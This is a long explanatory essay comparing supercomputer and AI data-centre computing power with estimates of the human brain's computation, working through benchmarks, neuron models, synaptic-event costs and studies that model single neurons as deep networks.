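| Format | π as stored |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | 3.141592653589793 |
| 32-bit | 3.1415927 |
| 16-bit | 3.140625 |
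| 8-bit | 3.25 |

The 8-bit version is so far off because the most common 8-bit format has no values between 3 and 3.25, and π is slightly closer to 3.25.

Shorter numbers take less work to multiply, both on a chip and by hand. Multiplying two four-digit numbers on paper takes sixteen single-digit multiplications, while multiplying two two-digit numbers takes four. A chip designer can therefore fit many more low-precision multipliers into the same area, and each memory read retrieves more numbers. According to *AI Chip Sales*, a database kept by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, a chip's peak speed usually scales inversely with the number of bits, so a chip can usually perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

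AI chips rely on this because neural networks tolerate rounding. An artificial neuron adds up thousands of products, and the rounding errors largely cancel because some are upwards and some are downwards. In a physics simulation that runs for millions of steps, however, small errors can build up from one step to the next. Epoch AI believes that the major AI laboratories now widely use 8-bit formats for both training and running models.

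TOP500 also has a test for this, called HPL-MxP, where MxP stands for mixed precision. The machine solves a dense system of equations quickly with short numbers, then uses longer ones to measure and correct the error until the answer is as accurate as 64-bit arithmetic would give. The score is the same FLOP count used for Linpack, divided by the shorter time.

El Capitan leads with 16.7 exaflops, 9.2 times its Linpack score. LineShine comes fourth with 7.92 exaflops, only 3.6 times its Linpack score. TOP500 attributes this smaller gain to LineShine's design, which uses general-purpose processors and has no separate chips for low-precision work. CHIE-4, which SoftBank built in Japan from Nvidia's AI chips, gains the most. Its score rises by a factor of 24.4, from 135 petaflops to about 3.3 exaflops.

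| Machine | HPCG (exaflops) | Linpack (exaflops) | Mixed precision (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 0.022 | 2.198 | 7.92 |
| El Capitan | 0.017 | 1.809 | 16.7 |
| Frontier | 0.014 | 1.353 | 11.4 |
| Aurora | 0.006 | 1.012 | 11.6 |

El Capitan's best score is almost a thousand times its worst. Its hardware is the same in all three tests.

It isn't clear which precision makes for a fair comparison with the brain. Sixteen digits seem far too many for a synapse, since some synapses release transmitter less than one time in ten when a spike arrives. If 8 or 16 bits are enough to represent a synaptic weight, then Linpack understates how fast a machine could do the brain's arithmetic. HPCG results are a reason to lower the estimate, because they show how much a machine slows down when it has to fetch each weight and use it only once.

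### The machines missing from the list

TOP500 ranks only machines whose owners submit a Linpack result, and most companies with large AI clusters don't. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place with 561 petaflops, is the only machine in the top ten that belongs to any of them. Only 27 new systems joined the November list, the fewest ever. In *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, Shilov (2026) links this to AI data centres taking up the new hardware.

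Epoch AI estimates the size of these data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures them in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. To convert another chip, it divides that chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. A data centre of a million H100-equivalents therefore has the same peak 8-bit speed as a million H100s, but may contain a different number of chips.

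At the end of November 2026, the largest site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX's AI division. Epoch AI put it at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, ahead of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 1.019 million. The record for a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, when it was 80,000.

Converting this to operations per second requires the speed of one H100. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a well-known scenario of AI's future, gives the chip's marketed performance as about 15,800 in a unit that multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits. Dividing by 8 bits gives 1,975 trillion, or about 1.98 × 10^15, operations per second. For the whole site:

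1.475 × 10^6 × 1.98 × 10^15 ≈ 2.9 × 10^21 8-bit FLOP/s

That is 2,900 exaflops, and it would be about half that at 16 bits. The 8-bit figure is about 1,300 times LineShine's 2.198 exaflops, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Colossus 2's is a theoretical peak and LineShine's is a measured speed for 64-bit numbers. Many AI chips have little hardware for 64-bit arithmetic, so Colossus 2 would do much worse on Linpack than the ratio suggests. El Capitan's mixed-precision score is a better comparison, and Colossus 2's peak is about 170 times that.

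Colossus 2 may also not be one machine. Epoch AI counts buildings up to roughly 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them. According to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a site can run many separate jobs or divide its chips among several users. LineShine's score, by contrast, comes from work on a single problem.

Still, the gap is so wide that the list is misleading about where the computing power is. China has the fastest machine on it, but Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Yet 7% of Colossus 2's 2.9 × 10^21 8-bit FLOP/s is 2 × 10^20, around ten times the total Linpack speed of all 500 ranked machines.

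Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that manufacturers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, or 4 × 10^22 8-bit FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. If that pace continued after the end of 2025, the total in late 2026 would be a little under 50 million H100-equivalents, or about 10^23 8-bit FLOP/s. This is again a theoretical peak, and some of the chips are not yet installed.

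### The break-even value

Dividing M by R, which lies between 10^13 and 10^15 synaptic events per second, gives the break-even value. For LineShine's Linpack speed the sums are:

- With the most synaptic events: 2.198 × 10^18 ÷ 10^15 ≈ 2,200 FLOPs per event
- With the fewest: 2.198 × 10^18 ÷ 10^13 ≈ 220,000 FLOPs per event

The other speeds give very different answers:

| Machine and measure | FLOP/s | Break-even if R = 10^15 | Break-even if R = 10^13 |
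|---|---|---|---|
| K, Linpack | 1.05 × 10^16 | 11 | 1,100 |
| LineShine, HPCG | 2.2 × 10^16 | 22 | 2,200 |
| LineShine, Linpack | 2.198 × 10^18 | 2,200 | 220,000 |
| El Capitan, mixed precision | 1.67 × 10^19 | 17,000 | 1.7 million |
| Colossus 2, 8-bit peak | 2.9 × 10^21 | 2.9 million | 290 million |

If a synaptic event counts as one or two FLOPs, as in the simple model of a neuron, the brain performs between 10^13 and 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. LineShine is then at least 1,100 times faster on Linpack and at least 11 times faster on HPCG. The slowest machine on the TOP500 list, at 2.857 petaflops, is also faster than the brain. Even if neurons averaged 10 Hz and R were 10^16, a synaptic event would have to count as 220 FLOPs for the brain to match LineShine on Linpack.

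The lead looks smaller when all AI chips are compared with all human brains. Divided among about 8 billion people, the chips' combined 10^23 FLOP/s comes to about 1.2 × 10^13 FLOP/s per person. At one FLOP per event, that only just matches a brain at the low end of the range for R and is about 1/80 of the high end.

A single brain exceeds LineShine's Linpack score only if each synaptic event counts as at least thousands of FLOPs. Madhavan's figure of an exaflop for the brain requires a similarly high value per event.

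## How many operations one neural signal is worth

The second premise needs a value for c, the number of FLOPs per synaptic event. For the brain to match LineShine on Linpack, c must be at least 2,200. Whether it is that high depends on how much of a neuron's biology counts as computation, because each process added to a model requires more arithmetic.

### Three models of a firing neuron

A simulation tracks a neuron's voltage in small time steps. At each step, the computer calculates the new voltage from the old one and any signals that have just arrived. In 2004 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich counted the operations this takes in several standard models. Carlsmith relies heavily on these counts but has not verified them.

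The cheapest is the integrate-and-fire model. Its voltage rises with each excitatory input, leaks back towards its resting value in between, and resets after a spike. Take a neuron that sits 12 millivolts above rest and fires at 15. In the next millisecond it gains 4 millivolts from its synapses and 0.5 from steady background activity, and loses a tenth of its voltage to the leak:

- 0.1 × 12 = 1.2
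- 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7
- −0.7 + 4 = 3.3
- 12 + 3.3 = 15.3

The machine then compares 15.3 with the threshold, records a spike and sets the voltage back to zero. That makes five operations for one millisecond, and Izhikevich's counts for models of this type range from about 5 to 13. The five operations don't include the additions that produced the 4 millivolts, one for each synaptic event.

The basic model can't reproduce some ordinary behaviour. For example, the most common excitatory cells in the cortex fire quickly when a stimulus begins and then slow down. Izhikevich wrote that the model "should be avoided by all means". His own model has a second variable, which builds up with each spike and makes the next one harder to trigger. Simulating one millisecond of a neuron's activity with it takes 13 FLOPs.

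The Hodgkin-Huxley model calculates how easily each type of ion can pass through a neuron's membrane, then computes the voltage from the resulting currents. Izhikevich counts 1,200 FLOPs per millisecond for this model, assuming steps of 0.1 milliseconds at 120 FLOPs each.

To get a total for the brain, multiply by 1,000 milliseconds and by 86 billion neurons:

| Model | FLOPs per neuron per millisecond | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons |
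|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 to 13 | 4.3 × 10^14 to 1.1 × 10^15 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1,200 | 1.0 × 10^17 |

Spread over R, the Hodgkin-Huxley total comes to between 100 and 10,000 FLOPs per synaptic event. LineShine's Linpack speed is still 21 times higher.

These totals assume that every neuron is updated at every step, whether or not it fires. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar instead counted, for each spike, the operations needed to simulate one millisecond of a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. At 10^10 to 10^11 spikes per second, this lowers the total from 10^17 to between 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s. However, some networks of integrate-and-fire neurons behave correctly only with steps of a thousandth of a millisecond, which would require 1,000 times as many operations per second as the table lists.

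Simple models predict the spikes of real neurons reasonably well. When experimenters inject a fluctuating current into a cell in a dish, these models predict 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons and 60 to 100% in one fast-spiking type. But the current goes straight into the soma and bypasses the dendrites, so these tests don't measure how much computation the dendrites do. Carlsmith concludes that matching the brain's abilities probably takes less computation than running a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron, and uses 10^17 FLOP/s as the high estimate for this part of the total.

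### Slow synapses and changing weights

In the simple model, a spike changes the receiving cell's voltage instantly. At a real synapse, the channels take time to open and close, so the effect rises and then fades. Synaptic conductance measures how easily ions flow through these channels at any moment. Its rise and fall affects how inputs combine, because two that arrive together push the voltage higher than two that arrive well apart.

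Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate allows 40 FLOPs per synaptic event for a response lasting 20 milliseconds, and at least 10 more for learning. With 240 trillion synapses and an average firing rate of 5 Hz, the sum is:

2.4 × 10^14 synapses × 5 Hz × 50 FLOPs = 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s

Sarpeshkar meant his estimate as a lower bound, but he assumed a high firing rate. At 0.1 to 1 Hz, the same synapses need 1.2 × 10^15 to 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

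Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought a model could summarise conductances with little computation or leave them out. Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 FLOPs per synaptic event for transmission. The upper figure covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves room for other complications, such as the randomness of transmitter release.

The arithmetic doesn't have to be very precise. Most published estimates of how finely a synapse's strength can vary come to five bits or fewer, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit operations would be precise enough.

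A simulation can also update its synapses at every time step instead of waiting for spikes. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 1,000 steps a second, that means 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, nearly all at synapses where no spike has arrived. Even at one FLOP per update, this takes more computation than 100 FLOPs per synaptic event would for the same number of synapses. Some large simulators update neurons at every step but synapses only when a spike arrives, so simulating neurons evidently doesn't require updating every synapse at every step.

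Learning adds operations because it changes the synapses' weights. The oldest family of learning rules, Hebbian rules, strengthens a synapse when the cells on both sides are active together. Suppose the weight is 0.5, the sending cell's activity is 3, the receiving cell's is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01. The change is 0.01 × 3 × 2 = 0.06, and the new weight is 0.56. This update takes two multiplications and one addition, for a total of three operations, which is the low end of the 3 to 5 FLOPs per update that Carlsmith gives for such rules.

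Other learning rules cost more:

- Gradient descent, the standard method for training artificial neural networks, works backwards from the network's errors to adjust each weight. The backward pass costs about as much as the forward one, so it roughly doubles the total. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does anything similar.
- A model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several linked variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't overwrite old ones. Carlsmith guesses, very tentatively, that it multiplies the cost by 2 to 30.
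- Second-order methods also use the curvature of the error, and their cost rises much faster than the size of the network. None of the experts Carlsmith spoke to proposed that the brain uses them.

Much of the physical change involved in learning is slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5% of dendritic spines disappeared and formed over two weeks, so modelling their growth would take few operations compared with 10^14 synaptic events a second. But the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may also adjust its ion channels as it learns, and these far outnumber its synapses. Modelling learning would then take considerably more operations.

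### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith adds these parts together:

| Part of the budget | Calculation | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic transmission | 10^13 to 10^15 events per second × 1 to 100 FLOPs | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Firing decisions | 10^11 neurons × 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Learning | 10^13 to 10^15 events per second × up to 100 FLOPs | below 10^13, up to 10^17 |
| Other signals | no meaningful addition | |

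The low figure for firing decisions assumes one operation every 10 milliseconds, as in a simple artificial neuron. The three parts add up to about three times the range for one of them, but Carlsmith rounds the total to 10^13 to 10^17.

The last row is a judgement about electric fields, glia, electrical synapses and chemicals that spread between cells. Most of these signals are slower or less precisely aimed than spikes, and by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. The case for leaving out electrical synapses is the weakest. They pass current continuously, so a model may have to update them every millisecond, while an ordinary synapse needs an update only about once a second. At those rates, electrical synapses would need more updates in total than ordinary synapses unless they were about a thousand times rarer.

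Carlsmith's median for a model of this type is around 10^15 FLOP/s, which is below the speed of the slowest machine on the TOP500 list. Considering all the methods together, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. Carlsmith puts the probability that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%, partly because of arguments from the physics of energy use. LineShine's Linpack speed is 22 times the top of the range, but its HPCG speed is about a fifth of the top of the range.

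These are the personal probabilities of Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, not neuroscience. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts but didn't try to get a representative sample, and warns that those who agreed to talk probably leaned towards lower figures. The similar ranges in the table don't independently support one another, because Carlsmith started with one FLOP per synaptic event, noticed that allowing up to 100 would cover many of the complications, and rounded the other ranges to fit.

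### Down to the molecules

In 2005 Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per synaptic event to cover interactions between inputs within the dendrites. With about 10^16 events per second, this gave 10^19 calculations per second, his upper bound for simulating a particular person's mind. His event count assumes 10^14 connections, each active at 200 Hz. At 0.1 to 1 Hz, the total falls to between 10^16 and 10^17, which no longer exceeds Carlsmith's range.

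The widest set of estimates comes from a 2008 study of whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain in software, by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. They worked out the cost at successive levels of detail, which Carlsmith summarises:

| Level of detail | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Populations of neurons in an analog network | 10^15 |
| Spiking neural network | 10^18 |
| Metabolome (the cell's small molecules) | 10^25 |
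| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

The operations per second needed at each level are the number of things to track, times the operations per update, times the updates per second. All three tend to increase at lower levels. The figures are rough, even for this subject. Carlsmith points out that for the spiking network, 10^15 items, at 10 FLOPs each per step and 1,000 steps a second, should make 10^19 FLOPs per second, not 10^18.

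At the most detailed level, all the AI chips in the world, which together perform about 10^23 FLOP/s, would take some three trillion years (10^20 seconds) to simulate one second of one brain. In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, most participants thought the necessary level of detail lay between the spiking network and the metabolome, two levels whose computing requirements still differ by a factor of ten million. The neuroscientist Henry Markram's own estimates differ by more than that. He put a very detailed simulation at 10^18 FLOP/s in 2012 and a molecular one at about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s in 2018.

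Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, count molecular events directly as operations. They define a "bio-op" as a small molecular change with a biological function, such as the making or breaking of a chemical bond. In the brain, they count transmitter molecules binding at synapses:

10^11 neurons × 10 Hz × 10^3 synapses × 10^4 molecules = 10^19 bio-ops per second

At 0.1 to 1 Hz, the total would be 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second. The paper also gives 10^15 to 10^18 if the unit is a neuron or synapse firing, and a few trillion if only the information in spike trains counts. Its figures for the same brain therefore differ by a factor of up to a few hundred thousand, depending on the unit.

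Lloyd and Reilly estimate that the whole body performs 10^20 to 10^22 bio-ops per second, about as many as their estimate of the logical operations performed by all the world's computers. But their inputs give a lower range. They assume that the body uses 1 to 10 watts for bio-ops and that each takes 0.1 to 1 electronvolt. One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, so the result should be 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^20 per second.

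The comparison also counts the brain's operations in a much finer unit than the computer's. An Nvidia V100, an AI chip already in wide use in 2020, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. If every transistor switched on every tick, the chip would produce 2 × 10^19 events per second, twice the brain's 10^19 bio-ops. Not all of them do, but counting the actual switches would still put one chip in roughly the same range as the brain. The V100 is normally rated by its useful output instead, which is about 10^14 FLOP/s.

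### Simulating a machine and doing its work

The V100 also shows why simulating a system can take far more operations than the system itself performs. Suppose a pocket calculator has 5,000 transistors and takes 1,000 clock ticks to add two numbers. A program that simulates it transistor by transistor, at one operation per transistor per tick, needs 5 million operations to get the sum. The calculator has performed only one addition, which the computer could have done directly.

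Carlsmith applies the method used for the brain to the V100 chip. An investigator who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and arrive at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times its actual capacity. Real simulations have similar overheads. Enthusiasts simulated the 6502 microprocessor transistor by transistor. On a computer with a billion ticks a second, the simulated chip ran at a thousand ticks a second, so each simulated tick took about a million of the computer's.

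Locusts jump away from objects on a collision course with them, and one of the neurons involved seems to use the biophysics of its dendrites and cell body to take logarithms, add and multiply. A faithful simulation of the neuron would have to track the voltages and currents that do this, but a program could calculate just the result in a handful of steps.

A computer may also need fewer operations to match a group of neurons than to match each neuron separately. Recordings suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent ways. Part of the reason may be that single neurons are unreliable, so the brain uses many to represent one quantity that a digital machine could store once.

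This suggests that mechanistic estimates, which count the brain's parts and events, may be too high. But the calculator example depends on knowing what a calculator is for. Nobody knows what most brain circuits calculate, so nobody can yet write the shorter program or say how much shorter it would be. A model at the wrong level could also leave out something essential, which would make the estimate too low.

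### Simulations on the scale of a brain

The largest simulation so far ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (*CerebroSim*, 2026) simulated 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses. They used brain scans to decide how many neurons to put in each small region and how strongly to connect the regions, then drew the individual connections at random. The synapses have fixed strengths, so the model can't learn. The team left learning out because biologists don't know enough about it to set its parameters for a whole brain.

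The run sustained 24.44 petaflops, only 1.1% of the combined peak of about 2.2 exaflops for the nodes it used. That speed is close to LineShine's 22 petaflops on HPCG, which supports the guess that simulating neurons resembles HPCG more than Linpack.

Besides looking up synapses in memory, the machine has to send many tiny messages between processors, as Feng and colleagues explain. The messages average 357 bytes, but network links work best with several thousand, so sending them one by one would use only about 4% of a link's capacity. The program therefore bundles messages heading the same way. It also avoids storing the synapses by regenerating a neuron's connections from the same random seed each time the neuron fires. This helped cut memory use to 22% of the original in a smaller test, but it requires arithmetic that a brain doesn't have to do.

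The simulation took about 2,900 seconds to run. Feng and colleagues don't say how long a period of brain activity it covered, so its speed relative to a living brain is unknown. They mention an earlier model, the 2024 Digital Brain, which had the same number of neurons but 47.8 trillion synapses and ran on 14,012 graphics processors.

A simulation of a mouse's cortex on Japan's Fugaku has far fewer neurons but much more detail. It has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). The program models each neuron as a branching tree of compartments and calculates the ion flows and voltage in each compartment, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. A blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), reports that one second of simulated activity took about 32 seconds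 to compute.

These figures make it possible to estimate what such detail costs. Feng and colleagues cite a speed of 7.31 petaflops for the mouse simulation, with 9 million neurons. If the 32 seconds refer to the same run, the sums are:

- 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 32 s ≈ 2.3 × 10^17 FLOPs per second of activity
- 2.3 × 10^17 ÷ (9 × 10^6 neurons) ≈ 2.6 × 10^10 FLOPs per neuron per second
- 2.6 × 10^10 × 8.6 × 10^10 neurons ≈ 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for a human brain

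That is over 20,000 times the Hodgkin-Huxley total and about 1,000 times LineShine's Linpack speed. It works out to at least 2.2 million FLOPs per synaptic event. The estimate is probably too high for a whole human brain, because most human neurons are in the cerebellum and many of those are much simpler than the cortical cells in the simulation. It also counts the operations needed to run a simulation. A mouse's cortex does not itself perform the 2.3 × 10^17 floating point operations per second used to simulate it, just as a calculator does not perform the 5 million used to simulate it doing an addition.

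Anton Arkhipov, one of the leaders of the mouse project, also co-wrote a survey of the field, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The report concludes that the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains are now memory and the connections between processors, not raw speed. This makes FLOP/s a poorer guide to what a machine can simulate than the 2008 estimates suggest. The report describes data as an even more basic limit, because researchers rarely have both the wiring and the activity of the same individual brain, and wiring diagrams usually lack the molecular information needed to tell what each connection does.

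Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. They leave open which level that should be and how much glia, proteins and electrical synapses matter. Seventeen years after Sandberg and Bostrom's table, researchers can run much larger models but still can't say which of the table's levels of detail is the right one.

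### Presuming that detail matters

Some scientists think that with so much unknown, biological detail should count as relevant until someone shows that it isn't. Stephen Larson, who works on OpenWorm, a project to simulate a nematode worm, told Carlsmith that the sensible default is the most conservative estimate of the computing needed. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter argued that evolution adds complexity rather than simplifying, and that many common simplifications in neuroscience rest on habit rather than evidence.

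Their best example is the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet Larson said that no model captured even half of the animal's behaviour. Successes with simple models may also be misleading, because researchers naturally report on the circuits where those models work. Zanichelli and colleagues note that models of the worm now reproduce specific behaviours, but this is still far short of a complete worm.

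The worm is weak evidence for a high operation count, though. If each of its 302 neurons needed 2.6 × 10^10 FLOPs per second, as in the mouse simulation, the total would be about 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of what one V100 can do. That much computing power is easy to get, so the obstacle is that researchers don't know what each neuron and synapse does.

Some evidence also suggests that the brain doesn't depend on its finest details. Random molecular events alter spike timing, yet people continue to think coherently. In one large simulation, a single added spike changed the activity of the whole network within half a second. A brain that relied on the exact timing of every spike would have trouble working under those conditions. Artificial neural networks perform complex tasks with very simple units, and engineers can often swap one type of unit for another.

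Larson's rule makes sense for someone building a simulation that must include everything essential. It works less well as an estimate of what the brain does, because it sets no limit on how much detail to count. Nobody has shown that the random motion of single molecules is irrelevant in every case, so the rule would lead to 10^43 FLOP/s. It would also overestimate the V100's performance by a factor of at least 200,000. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes how scientists should study the brain from how someone should bet now on what they will find, and argues that being unable to rule out a high figure doesn't make it the best guess.

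Zanichelli and colleagues propose to settle the matter by experiment. Researchers would measure the wiring, activity and molecular make-up of the same individual worms, fish larvae and fruit flies, build models with as much of this detail as possible, and find out which details a model needs to behave like the animal. Until someone does this, a high value for c needs evidence that a particular process performs computation, and most of the evidence people offer concerns dendrites.

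## Modelling a single neuron as a deep network

The best-known argument for a high value of c is based on the dendrites of a single neuron. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a rat neuron, and the network that succeeded had seven layers. Quanta Magazine put the result at about 1,000 artificial neurons for one biological neuron. If every neuron in the human brain needed such a network, the total would be about 10^21 FLOP/s, hundreds of times LineShine's Linpack speed.

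An artificial neural network consists of layers of units, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers, and a deep network has several of them.

### A simple neuron first

The three researchers, all at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, began with an integrate-and-fire neuron, which takes the least computation of the models described above. They gave it 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory synapses, sent random spikes to all of them and recorded what the neuron did over 5,000 simulated seconds. They then trained a network on this recording to predict whether the neuron would fire in each millisecond, given the input spikes from the previous 80 milliseconds.

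One hidden unit was enough. Training gave excitatory synapses positive weights and inhibitory synapses negative weights, although the synapses weren't labelled by type. The weights also shrank for older spikes, at the same rate as the model's voltage leaks away.

The researchers scored each network by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". For every millisecond, the network produces a number between 0 and 1 for how likely a spike is. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike got a higher number than a randomly chosen one without. For example, if a network gave 0.9 and 0.4 to two milliseconds with spikes, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to three without, it would rank five of the six possible pairs correctly. The error would be ranking the 0.5 above the 0.4, and the AUC would be 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The network with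 a single hidden unit scored 0.9971.

These scores are hard to interpret when spikes are rare. A neuron that fires once a second is silent in 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. At an AUC of 0.991, the network rates about nine of those silent milliseconds (0.9%), on average, as more likely to contain a spike than the one that does. Some of the nine may be right next to the spike, since a prediction that is one millisecond off gets no credit. Quanta describes the standard as "99% accuracy", but AUC doesn't measure the share of milliseconds predicted correctly. A network that always predicted silence would be right 99.9% of the time and have an AUC of 0.5.

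### The pyramidal neuron

The real target was a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. (The cortex has six layers of cells, which are unrelated to the layers of an artificial network.) The researchers used a model of this cell published in 2011, which divides it into hundreds of small compartments and calculates the ion flows in each.

They placed one excitatory and one inhibitory input on each of 639 compartments, 1,278 inputs in total. Together, these inputs received up to about 16,000 random spikes a second, roughly as many as 8,000 excitatory synapses firing once a second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses firing four times a second would deliver. The simulated neuron fired about once a second.

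Fully connected networks, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, did not fit well, but a temporal convolutional network did. Each of its units takes input from a short stretch of recent activity in the layer below and applies the same weights at every millisecond, so deeper layers can combine patterns from further back in time. With seven layers of 128 units, it reached an AUC of 0.9911 and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the voltage at the cell body. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. Beniaguev told Quanta that three or four had seemed likely beforehand.

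### How NMDA receptors make inputs interact

Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, one of at least two types of receptor that respond to the transmitter glutamate at excitatory synapses. Another type, the AMPA receptor, opens whenever glutamate binds to it. The NMDA receptor also needs the local voltage to rise, because at the resting voltage a magnesium ion blocks its channel. Other synapses nearby can cause this rise.

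Beniaguev and colleagues used a standard formula for the fraction B of the NMDA conductance that is unblocked at a voltage of V millivolts:

B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.08 × V) ÷ 3.57)

At −70 millivolts, close to rest, e^5.6 is about 270, and B = 1 ÷ (1 + 270 ÷ 3.57), or 1.3%. If activity at neighbouring synapses raises the voltage to −40 millivolts, B rises to 12.7%. The same spike at the same synapse now produces about ten times as much conductance, which raises the voltage further and unblocks more receptors nearby. When enough synapses on one branch are active together, this feedback escalates into a local surge called an NMDA spike.

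In the simple model of a neuron, each input adds its weight to the total regardless of the other inputs. In the model with NMDA receptors, the effect of an input depends on which of its neighbours are active. It also depends on timing over a longer period, because the NMDA current fades over about 70 milliseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the AMPA current.

When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors but left the other ion channels in the dendrites, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. They also sent in more spikes to make up for the lost NMDA current and keep the neuron firing about once a second. The last column below converts each AUC into the average number of silent milliseconds per second that rank above a spike.

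| Neuron model | Imitating network | AUC | Silent milliseconds ranked above a spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 1 hidden unit | 0.9971 | 3 |
| Pyramidal, no NMDA receptors | 1 layer of 128 units | 0.9913 | 9 |
| Pyramidal, with NMDA receptors | 7 layers of 128 units | 0.9911 | 9 |
| Pyramidal, with NMDA receptors | 1 layer of 128 units | 0.9769 | 23 |

The one-layer network still modelled the full neuron with some success, but it made about two and a half times as many ranking errors as the deep network.

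The researchers also studied one dendritic branch by itself, with nine NMDA synapses. A network with four hidden units was enough to predict the branch's effect on the cell body. One of those units responded most when the synapses fired in sequence from the tip of the branch towards the cell body, so even a single branch can be sensitive to the order of its inputs.

### Human neurons and rat neurons

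In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, including Beniaguev, Segev and London, fixed the network at three layers of 128 units and measured how well it imitated different neurons, instead of looking for the smallest network that could imitate a given neuron. With this method, a worse fit means a more complicated cell. PNAS published the final version in July 2026.

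They modelled 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons, three from each of four levels of the cortex, and adjusted the random input until every model fired once a second. Then they converted the AUC into a Functional Complexity Index:

index = log10(1000 × (1 − AUC)) ÷ log10(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

The bottom of the fraction is log10(100), which is 2. An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives 1. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues' data release, *FCI neuron TCNs* (2026), lists an AUC of 0.99277 for one human neuron from the upper cortex:

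- 1 − 0.99277 = 0.00723
- 1000 × 0.00723 = 7.23
- log10(7.23) ≈ 0.86
- 0.86 ÷ 2 = 0.43

A comparable rat neuron had an AUC of 0.99763, which gives 0.19. The averages were 0.38 for the human cells and 0.22 for the rat cells, and the lowest human value, 0.31, was above the highest rat value, 0.25. These averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.9942 and 0.9972, so the network made about twice as many ranking errors on human neurons as on rat ones.

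Part of the difference comes from the shape of the cells. When the researchers gave all 24 neurons rat synapses, the human neurons still scored higher, but by less. The total surface area of the dendrites accounted for 74% of the variation in the index, while the number of branches by itself mattered little.

The synapses contributed more. The models of human synapses have a larger NMDA conductance that depends more steeply on voltage. On one branch of a human cell, the response at the cell body began to rise steeply once about 35 human-type synapses were active together, but it did not do so even with 50 rat-type synapses. Human synapses also raised the index of rat cells. Changing only the conductance or only the steepness had little effect.

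That second cause is open to dispute. The human synapse values come from *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* (2018), which modelled six cells from the human temporal cortex. Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues (2022) compared human and rodent neurons and found the human ones less able to generate NMDA spikes, which they attributed to wider dendrites. Aizenbud and colleagues cite this result as conflicting but use the 2018 values.

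The index ranks neurons but doesn't measure how many operations each is equivalent to. Its inventors point out that its values depend on the network used for comparison, though they report that the ranking stayed nearly the same whether the network had two layers or seven. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* likewise describes one human and one rat neuron, where networks of every depth tested fit the human neuron less well.

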